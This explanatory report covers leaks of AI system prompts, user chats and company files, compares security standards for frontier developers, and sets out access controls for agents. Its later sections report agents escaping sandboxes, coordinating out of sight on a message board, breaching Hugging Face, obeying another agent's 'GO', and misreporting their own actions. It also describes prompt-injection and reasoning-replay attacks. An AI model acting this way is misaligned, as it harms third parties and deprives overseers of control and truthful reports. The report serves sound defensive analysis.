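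One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot with a prompt that sets a transfer limit of $5,000 a day. If only the model enforces the limit, a customer who persuades the model to ignore it can transfer more, whether or not she has read the prompt. If the bank's payment system checks every transfer, a customer who extracts the prompt learns the limit but can't exceed it. OWASP concludes that the disclosure itself isn't the real risk, and adds that attackers can work out many of a chatbot's rules just by using it.

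Zheng and colleagues take disclosure more seriously because a prompt can reveal the exceptions to a model's rules. An attacker who learns that the model answers more fully in an educational context, for example, can pretend to be a teacher. Their concern is fair, since reading a rule is quicker than discovering it by trial and error. But secrecy isn't a dependable defense. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT vulnerable to prompt extraction, and they point to public GitHub collections with the prompts of more than 30 AI products. Developers should therefore assume that a determined attacker already has the prompt.

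### The case for publishing prompts

If a prompt contains no secrets and will probably leak anyway, the provider might as well publish it. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its web and mobile apps, and xAI has put Grok's on GitHub. xAI announced this in May 2025, after someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

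The Grok episode is a good argument for publishing system prompts. A few sentences in a prompt can change what millions of people read, and a company can add them in minutes without retraining the model. Users can't tell from one odd answer whether the model made a mistake or followed an instruction. If the company publishes each version of the prompt, outsiders can look for the instruction.

This only works if the published prompt is the one in use, which extraction can help the public check. When Zheng and colleagues extracted Grok 4.1 Fast's instructions, the result scored 0.89 for similarity with the official text. That suggests the two largely match, but a company could leave out one controversial sentence without lowering the score much.

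When a provider publishes its system prompts, competitors can copy them and attackers no longer need to extract the rules. The provider loses least when the prompts are already stored on users' computers. Zheng and colleagues got Claude Code's entire prompt of almost 7,000 tokens by asking for it, and other people had already recovered the prompts of its helper agents by taking apart the published program.

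### Strangers' chats in ChatGPT

System prompts belong to companies, but providers also hold what users have typed. On Monday, March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch users' data from a cache, a fast temporary store. The servers shared a set of connections to this cache. Suppose two users, Alice and Ben, were online at the same time:

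1. A server asked the cache for Alice's data over one of the shared connections.
2. The server cancelled the request before reading the reply, so Alice's data stayed in the connection.
3. The server then used the same connection to ask for Ben's data and picked up the reply that was already waiting.
4. Usually the reply was of the wrong type and caused an error. If the type happened to match, Ben saw Alice's data.

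At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Someone else might also have seen the first message of a newly created conversation.

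OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached a stranger, because the stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours. It did not say how many people were affected or how many had seen strangers' chat titles, and it couldn't rule out earlier cases.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. As with the 2026 replay flaw, the software had not checked that the data was in the right place.

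### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked for weak points in DeepSeek's public systems. They checked which connections about 30 of its internet addresses accepted. Within minutes they found a database that required no password and let anyone run commands from a web browser.

One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from January 6. The entries included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz had full control of the database. It thought an attacker might also have been able to copy files from the server, but did not try this for ethical reasons.

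DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Wiz published its findings on January 29 (date inferred from Fortune, 2025). Wiz did not say how many users' chats the logs contained, how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it. Wiz has an interest in publicizing such mistakes because it sells protection against them, but its description is specific and DeepSeek's quick repair supports it.

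### Shared chats in search results

In other cases the software worked as its designers intended, but users misunderstood it. ChatGPT lets users create a link to a conversation, and in 2025 the sharing window had a checkbox that let search engines find the conversation. In July, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some about intimate personal matters. OpenAI soon removed the option. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that had given people too many chances to share things by accident, and said the company was working to remove the pages from search results.

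Grok's share button created a public web page without asking users whether search engines could list it. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 of these conversations. Someone who sends a link to one friend probably expects only that friend to read it. A provider can meet that expectation by adding one line of code to each shared page that tells search engines not to list it. ChatGPT asked users to tick a box before their conversations could be listed, so far fewer were, but some users evidently ticked it without understanding what it did.

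### Anthropic's unpublished files

On March 26, 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files from Anthropic's website system were open to the public. Most were images and other leftovers from old blog posts, but the files also included plans for a private retreat for chief executives and a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote in the draft that it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

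Anthropic stored its website's text and images in an outside company's system, which made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic attributed the exposure to human error in configuring the system. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* explains that an outsider could find the draft because the system answered requests from anyone, a feature Anthropic's website didn't need. The draft dated from March 13, so it may have been readable for almost two weeks.

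Anthropic's first fix was incomplete. After the company removed the draft, the writer at iter.ca found that the system kept old versions of every document and that anyone could still retrieve them by date. He reported this to Anthropic at 10 p.m. on March 26. The company replied nine minutes later, and by the next morning it had blocked all access without a login.

Five days after the first report, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code. Companies normally distribute such programs as compressed code that is hard to read. According to *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic’s Secrets* (Ng, 2026), Anthropic's package also contained a source map, a file that programmers use to trace compressed code back to the original. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

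Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it involved no customer data or credentials. The leak did not include the model weights either, but it gave competitors a detailed view of how the product works and revealed some of Anthropic's defenses against distillation, which depend partly on secrecy.

A security researcher told Nolan that someone had probably bypassed the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, those checks missed half a million lines of internal code in a public package. They should have caught it, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

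### Causes and safeguards

Only the system prompt leaks depended on how language models behave. The rest came from mistakes any software company can make, or from a sharing feature that users misunderstood.

| Exposure | Cause | How long it lasted | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Model behavior | Continuing | Keep secrets out of prompts |
| ChatGPT chat titles and payment details | Software fault | Nine hours, possibly longer | Check that data belongs to the user who receives it |
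| DeepSeek logs | Configuration error | Unknown | Require a login; delete logs sooner |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats | Product design | Until removal from search results | Keep shared pages out of search engines by default |
| Mythos draft | Configuration error | Up to about two weeks | Make uploads private by default |
| Claude Code source | Release error | Not disclosed | Inspect each package before release |

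Conversations can also leak through a model's behavior. Serpa and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a stranger planted a message in a public Slack channel. Slack's AI assistant treated the message as an instruction and leaked data from a user's private channels through a link. Storing public and private channels in separate databases would not have prevented the leak, because the assistant had legitimate access to both.

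The standard remedies for the ordinary mistakes take little effort. A release check can reject any package that contains a source map or is much larger than the previous version. If DeepSeek had deleted its logs after two days, its database would still have been open, but Wiz would have found far fewer chats in it. Old versions of documents need a retention limit too, because a deleted file may otherwise remain readable, as Anthropic discovered.

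Users, journalists, a security company and at least one programmer found or publicized every one of the ordinary mistakes in the table. Providers therefore benefit from making it easy to report mistakes they missed and from answering those reports quickly. Attackers can look for these mistakes too, and Nolan notes that AI coding tools now make it much easier to scan public systems for forgotten files.

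### What the companies told users

OpenAI's 2023 account was by far the fullest. The company took the service down on the day of the fault and published its explanation that Friday, according to Paganini's *OpenAI* (2023). Within four days, users could read what had gone wrong, which details a stranger might have seen and during which hours. OpenAI also contacted the subscribers whose payment details might have leaked. It had a strong reason to explain the fault, since users had already posted about the strange chat titles.

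DeepSeek quickly secured its database, but the public learned of the exposure from Wiz, which mentioned no notice to users in its post. Notice mattered because anyone whose API key was in the logs needed to replace it. A company that leaves a database open may also be unable to tell whose data strangers have read unless it has kept separate access records.

Anthropic confirmed both of its exposures when Fortune asked and briefly explained what caused each. It had less of a duty to notify anyone because, by its own account, no customer data was involved. But it didn't publish the technical details of the Mythos leak, and the fullest explanation came from the programmer who found that the deleted draft was still readable.

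## Security standards for frontier developers

No company reported losing its model weights in any of these leaks. But security standards for AI developers mainly protect weights, so a developer could meet most of these standards and still expose its users' conversations or its models' hidden reasoning.

### RAND's five levels

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a scale from RAND, an American research organization, to describe the security they think powerful models need. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

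| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews; a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
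| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one undiscovered fault doesn't give an attacker the weights.

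The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a standard for data centers at that level, which gives developers a target but doesn't show that any of them has reached it.

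RAND's study focuses "exclusively on the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights". It calls source code, training data and the misuse of legitimate APIs important but leaves them out. It still covers some of what a model writes, because it counts distillation, a form of mimicry, as an attack. At SL3, it recommends limiting how many requests one set of credentials can make. Attackers could easily avoid that limit by using many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

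At SL5, RAND recommends that a model take a constant time to run, which could also prevent someone timing the replies from learning how long it reasons. Other measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the hardware, work only because weights are so large. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, and the company might notice in that time. A 12,000-token piece of reasoning takes up about 50 kilobytes, so copying it would take a twentieth of a second.

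RAND has since adapted the scheme to research knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 ways to steal the insights behind AI progress and proposes five more levels for protecting them. Such insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. This extension covers more of a developer's own secrets, but users' conversations are a different kind of asset, and exposing them would harm different people.

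### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic now says the policy rested on promises to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of model weights, if a model reached a dangerous level of ability. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that could sabotage important work, and one for models that could automate research. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should show that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the apps and APIs people use to access the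 model.

Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models that could help develop new weapons of mass destruction or automate research with security roughly at RAND's SL4, but it says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations alone. For its own models, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections, known as ASL-3, which include classifiers, access controls and "a number of noteworthy security controls". In 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of security controls it was planning, including fake model weights to catch intruders, approval by several people before anyone could access the real weights, and regular audits of cloud settings. Some of these controls would also protect training techniques and other secrets.

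Anthropic has narrowed its security commitments twice. In October 2024, it removed protection against distillation from its ASL-2 standard, on the grounds that models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released the Claude 4 models, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. It argued that people intent on making weapons were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them. These arguments are reasonable for catastrophic risks, but they don't address competitors who want hidden reasoning or employees who want a customer's data.

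The policy also requires a public roadmap, with goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The current security goal, set for July 1, 2027, is to harden the company's systems against attempts to compromise its "model weights, model training, etc." In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, Anthropic may finish hardening its systems months after it has the models it most needs to protect.

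In an earlier goal, listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company promised to study whether changing how long it keeps customers' data could improve its safeguards, because deleting conversations makes misuse harder to detect. It completed the study in March 2026 and decided not to set a further roadmap goal. The goal was mainly about using logs as evidence of what users were doing, but keeping more logs also leaves more data for attackers to steal.

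In another project, to protect the integrity of model outputs, Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic and has built a prototype to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an intruder had tampered with a model, but it probably wouldn't have stopped replay, because the replayed blocks were genuine.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. They share each risk report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can ask for an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance,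 not substantive outcomes", so a company with weak security could pass if it had written the required reports.

Critics disagree about how much the rewrite matters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers that a company be honest about its limits rather than make promises it won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For security, thezvi's objection seems stronger, because outsiders can judge a model's public behavior to some extent but can't inspect how a company stores its weights or keys.

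### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguards on two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For one with Critical capability, it must also do so during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

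"Sufficiently" is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's notes on the 2025 version, calls the proposed safeguards against misuse sensible but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This vagueness matters more now that OpenAI has a model in the top category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

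OpenAI had already begun rewriting the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement released the same day, OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These changes mostly aim to keep a powerful model from escaping or doing harm, and would do less to protect a customer whose conversation was leaking through a working product.

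The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, uses RAND's scale to recommend security for models that reach "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It recommends security in line with SL2 for most misuse risks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. This security is meant to prevent *exfiltration*, the theft of a model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind decides for itself when a model has reached a critical capability level.

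All three frameworks base their security requirements on how dangerous a model is. A weak chatbot whose logs contained the medical histories of a million people would reach none of their security thresholds, although a thief could do a great deal of harm with those logs.

### Law and public commitments

GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for AI regulation in California and elsewhere. This may help explain why the new laws, like the frameworks, concentrate on weights.

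Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights, and lists circumvention of safety measures among the dangers to consider.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Its security commitment addresses risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Signatories have to state which attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders and company insiders. The detailed measures mostly protect unpublished model parameters. Signatories also commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving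 their models within five days.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, including information about security practices, and evaluate models itself. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

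California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Developers choose their own security level, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

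Developers can limit that risk by keeping their legal promises separate from their broader ones. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework written for the Californian and European rules. It said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A developer that breaks its broader promises may therefore face no legal penalty.

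SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its provision on model weights covers unauthorized access only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so that provision might not require a developer to report that a rival stole its model if nobody was hurt.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 addresses a weakness in California's approach by providing for audits, which can check whether a developer has followed its published framework. But an auditor who checks only how a company protects its weights has no reason to test its API for replayed reasoning.

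President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No law requires the companies to follow it.

### What each standard covers

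The table also includes the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, because it protects the personal data that most AI rules do not cover.

| Standard | Asset protected | Attacker assumed | Evidence required | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Weights | Amateurs to leading states | None; guidance only | None | None |
| Anthropic's policy | Weights and dangerous capabilities | Small teams at first; states at the top threshold | Risk report every three to six months | Yearly procedural review; full review in some cases | None in the policy |
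| OpenAI's framework | Models with dangerous capabilities | Depends on the risk | Internal safety reviews | Oversight by a board committee | None in the framework |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Weights | Those at RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Internal assessments | At the company's discretion | None in the framework |
| EU AI Act and Code | Model and infrastructure, especially unpublished weights | Outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | Safety framework and model reports | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
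| California's SB 53 | Unpublished weights | Internal or external parties | Published framework; incident reports | Attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Published framework; incident reports | State regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Not limited to one asset | None specified | Internal controls | External auditor | None |
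| EU privacy law | Personal data | Anyone without authorization | Proof of suitable protection | Data protection authorities | Up to 2% of turnover or €10 million for security failures |

RAND has also studied how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and found that effective regimes have capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. The company frameworks have requirements but no outside enforcement. California can impose penalties but has little routine verification. The EU formally has all four, though its enforcement powers are only a few months old and its AI rules are vague about hidden text.

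### Testing the standards on the replay flaw

A useful test of these standards is whether any of them would have required a provider to find, fix or report the flaw that let people decode encrypted reasoning. The flaw is relevant because it exposed both trade secrets and personal data without exposing the model weights.

RAND's security levels would have helped only indirectly. A bug bounty is an SL2 measure, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had one, but Matthew Green's reports through them didn't lead to a fix. SL3 measures include monitoring for malicious requests, but a developer watching for weight theft might not treat a request to copy out some text as malicious.

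RAND's scale also ranks attackers by their resources, and this attack required few. A customer with ordinary API access could carry it out for far less than a hacking operation costs. A developer that had spent heavily on defending against intelligence agencies would still have been vulnerable to this attack.

Among the company frameworks, Anthropic's comes nearest to requiring a repair, because it covers what people do on its product surfaces. If decoded reasoning had given users real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would have had to account for it in its safety case. Panfilov and colleagues recovered only car-theft methods, which fall far below that threshold. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also deal with severe harm, so they wouldn't clearly have required a repair either.

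California's provisions on securing model weights and reporting their theft wouldn't have applied, because nobody copied or altered the weights. New York's law wasn't yet in force.

The AI Act is less clear. The Commission could argue that adequate protection for a model includes stopping one customer from using it to decrypt another's reasoning, and that replay circumvented a safety measure. A provider could respond that the attackers used its API normally and never entered its infrastructure. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, after the researchers had run their main tests. The Code's reporting duty would probably depend on whether the Commission considered the flaw a serious cybersecurity breach. Theft of a model's weights would be a much clearer example of such a breach.

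European privacy law applies to the flaw more directly than any of the AI rules. It requires organizations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and to test their protections regularly. It treats unauthorized disclosure as a breach, and an organization that controls the data must usually notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering it. A company that processes data on a customer's behalf, as an API provider often does, must tell the customer instead.

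Providers would have a defense, since the users had published the logs. But the text they published was encrypted so that only the provider could read it, and the provider's server then decrypted it for strangers. The exposure looks more like the provider's failure than the user's, at least for people whose names and addresses appeared nowhere else in the log. The duty would cover only personal data, so a provider could leave its own trade secrets exposed without breaking this law.

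So privacy law could have required a provider to fix, and perhaps report, the part of the flaw that exposed people's data. But none of the AI-specific standards clearly required a provider to look for the flaw.

### Whether standards should cover more than weights

Developers have good reason to protect weights first. RAND points out that weights combine the results of a developer's computing power, data and research in one file. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and can run the model without filters or monitoring, for less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's 2024 estimate. The developer also can't recall a stolen model, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs within weeks of learning about replay.

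Weights are also easier to protect than most other secrets because they are large, few people need to read them directly, and a company can keep them in a few places. A standard that covered every log and document as strictly would cost far more to meet, and developers might respond by doing all of it badly.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses an asset and the public may face a dangerous model, whereas a leak of logs or hidden reasoning harms users' privacy. Users can do little to prevent such a leak because they can't inspect the provider's systems. Most exposures that have become public so far have involved logs or hidden reasoning. Weight theft could do much more harm, but a standard that focuses only on it would not address these more common exposures.

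AI standards that protect weights and privacy laws that protect users may not be enough to protect hidden reasoning. A security team guarding the weights may see an encrypted block of reasoning as harmless output, while a privacy team may assume it is safe because it is unreadable. System prompts and tool records can be overlooked in the same way, as can the keys that a provider uses to encrypt reasoning, which are only a few dozen bytes long and aren't part of the weights.

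A better standard would keep the strictest rules for weights, list the other things a provider hides, and name an attacker to defend against for each. For encrypted reasoning, this would be a paying customer who has found someone else's transcript. The provider could show an outside tester that a block of encrypted reasoning from one account fails in another, and that its cheaper models won't reproduce reasoning written by its best ones. The test would take days and wouldn't require access to the weights. Under such a standard, a provider that had promised to keep blocks within one account could hardly have answered Green's May report by saying that replay had no security implications.

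## Requirements before a system gets access to data, tools and networks

A provider can protect its model weights and its users' conversations and still run an agent that damages someone else's computers. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests, though nobody had asked them to. Anyone who connects an agent to private data, tools or a network needs to know beforehand what it could do there and who could stop it.

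### Grades of access

How much a system's access matters depends on what it can read and change, what else it can reach from there, and how far people can undo its actions. Suppose a company that runs an online booking service for medical clinics uses three AI assistants. One reads the staff calendar, another edits the service's source code, and the third holds *production credentials*, the passwords and keys to the live service that patients use.

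| | Calendar reader | Code editor | Holder of production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Staff names and appointments | Source code, and any secrets left in it | Patients' records |
| Can change | Nothing | Code, usually before release | Live data and running software |
| Can reach | The calendar service | The repository and sites that supply software | Every system the credentials open |
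| Can people undo the harm? | Not if a private appointment leaks | Usually, until the code goes live | Often not |

One extra permission can move an assistant up a grade. If the calendar reader can also send email, a malicious invitation could make it leak the week's appointments. If the company publishes every code change automatically, the code editor can in effect change the live service.

A skilled agent may gain access to systems that nobody connected it to, so the company should grade each assistant by what its abilities could plausibly let it reach, not just by its permissions.

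### What failed in the 2026 incidents

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had very little official access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products were absent. The agents escaped the sandboxes, exchanged discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

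Isolation failed first, but OpenAI also missed chances to limit the damage. It had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what was happening. They closed some routes and let the tests resume, and by July 8 the agents had found new routes.

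Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on July 21, ten days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had also reached other outside systems.

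Anthropic's failure was simpler but lasted longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfigured test environment, run by a third party, that gave Claude models internet access they should not have had. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. According to a follow-up letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reported the incidents on July 30. The organization affected in April is unlikely to have learned of the intrusion before late July unless it detected the intrusion itself.

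In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A model's judgment about whether it is being tested is evidently a poor substitute for a closed network.

An OpenAI agent also gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face case. People whose details are stored in a government health system can't avoid this risk by choosing a different AI provider.

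The same models are probably less dangerous in ordinary use than these incidents suggest. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. But OpenAI measured this itself, on a test it built after the incident, and an ordinary customer's network is usually much easier to move through than a sandbox built to contain a hacking test.

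### Limiting what an agent can reach

*Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its task requires. The booking company's code editor needs to propose changes but not to publish them or read patients' records. The OpenAI agents kept gaining privileges that no ExploitGym task needed, which made each flaw they found more useful to them. OpenAI has since reduced its *standing privileges*, permissions that stay in place when nobody is using them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

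Making credentials expire quickly helps most with those that people have forgotten. During the July attack, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and all of them still allowed changes to files. They would almost certainly have been useless if they had expired an hour after their owners created them. Expiry would have helped less with the newer credentials that the agents took from the servers they entered, because a fast agent can do a lot in an hour.

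Network limits determine where a system can send data and what it can fetch. Both companies believed they had such limits, and Anthropic's case shows how easily a wrong setting can defeat them. OpenAI said in November that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The booking company's assistant needs to reach the outside world, but the company can allow only the few addresses it needs and block the rest. The company should then have someone test the block from inside.

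Separating users' data limits how far one breach can spread. If the company gives each clinic's assistant credentials for that clinic's records alone, an assistant that makes a mistake or is hijacked can't read another clinic's records. At Hugging Face, the agents moved from one server to several clusters and collected credentials across four regions. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but pooled what they had learned, so it's sensible to separate the agents as well as the data. The replay flaw had a similar cause, since providers' servers accepted one customer's encrypted reasoning when another customer submitted it.

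### Records, approval and stopping

A complete log records what the agent read, every tool call and its result, and whose authority the agent used. Anthropic found its April incident only because it had kept old test records and went back through them. OpenAI's September guidelines call for tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts, for instance in accounts where records can be added but not changed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

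The booking company should have its own software write the log, because a model's account of its work may be wrong. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But a complete log of the third assistant's work would contain patients' data, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the records and delete it on a schedule.

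Human approval matters most for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record or sending data outside the company. The same report says that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes proceeded without asking the user's permission. One July agent did hesitate, reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Approval therefore has to come through a channel that no agent can write to, and the software that performs the action has to check for it. Staff who are asked to approve every small step will soon approve without reading, so the company should request approval only for irreversible ones.

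Someone must also be able to withdraw access quickly. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). The control is built into the systems that run the models, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch. Customers also need to be able to withdraw access themselves, so that the booking company, for example, can cancel the third assistant's credentials without waiting for the provider to notice a problem.

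Staff need to know when to use a fast switch. OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when the company ran its newer monitors on records of the July attack, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That test may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the July attack in mind.

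OpenAI's network limit failed again on September 20, when a model in training got through a gap in the settings and reached the internet. This time, monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### Outside tests and incident reports

A developer's own tests can miss serious problems. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behavior, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no legitimate solution. These tests will help if future failures are similar.

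Outside testers may think of failures that a company's own testers don't. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study how AI models behave. It promised them the access each assessment requires, which may include unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

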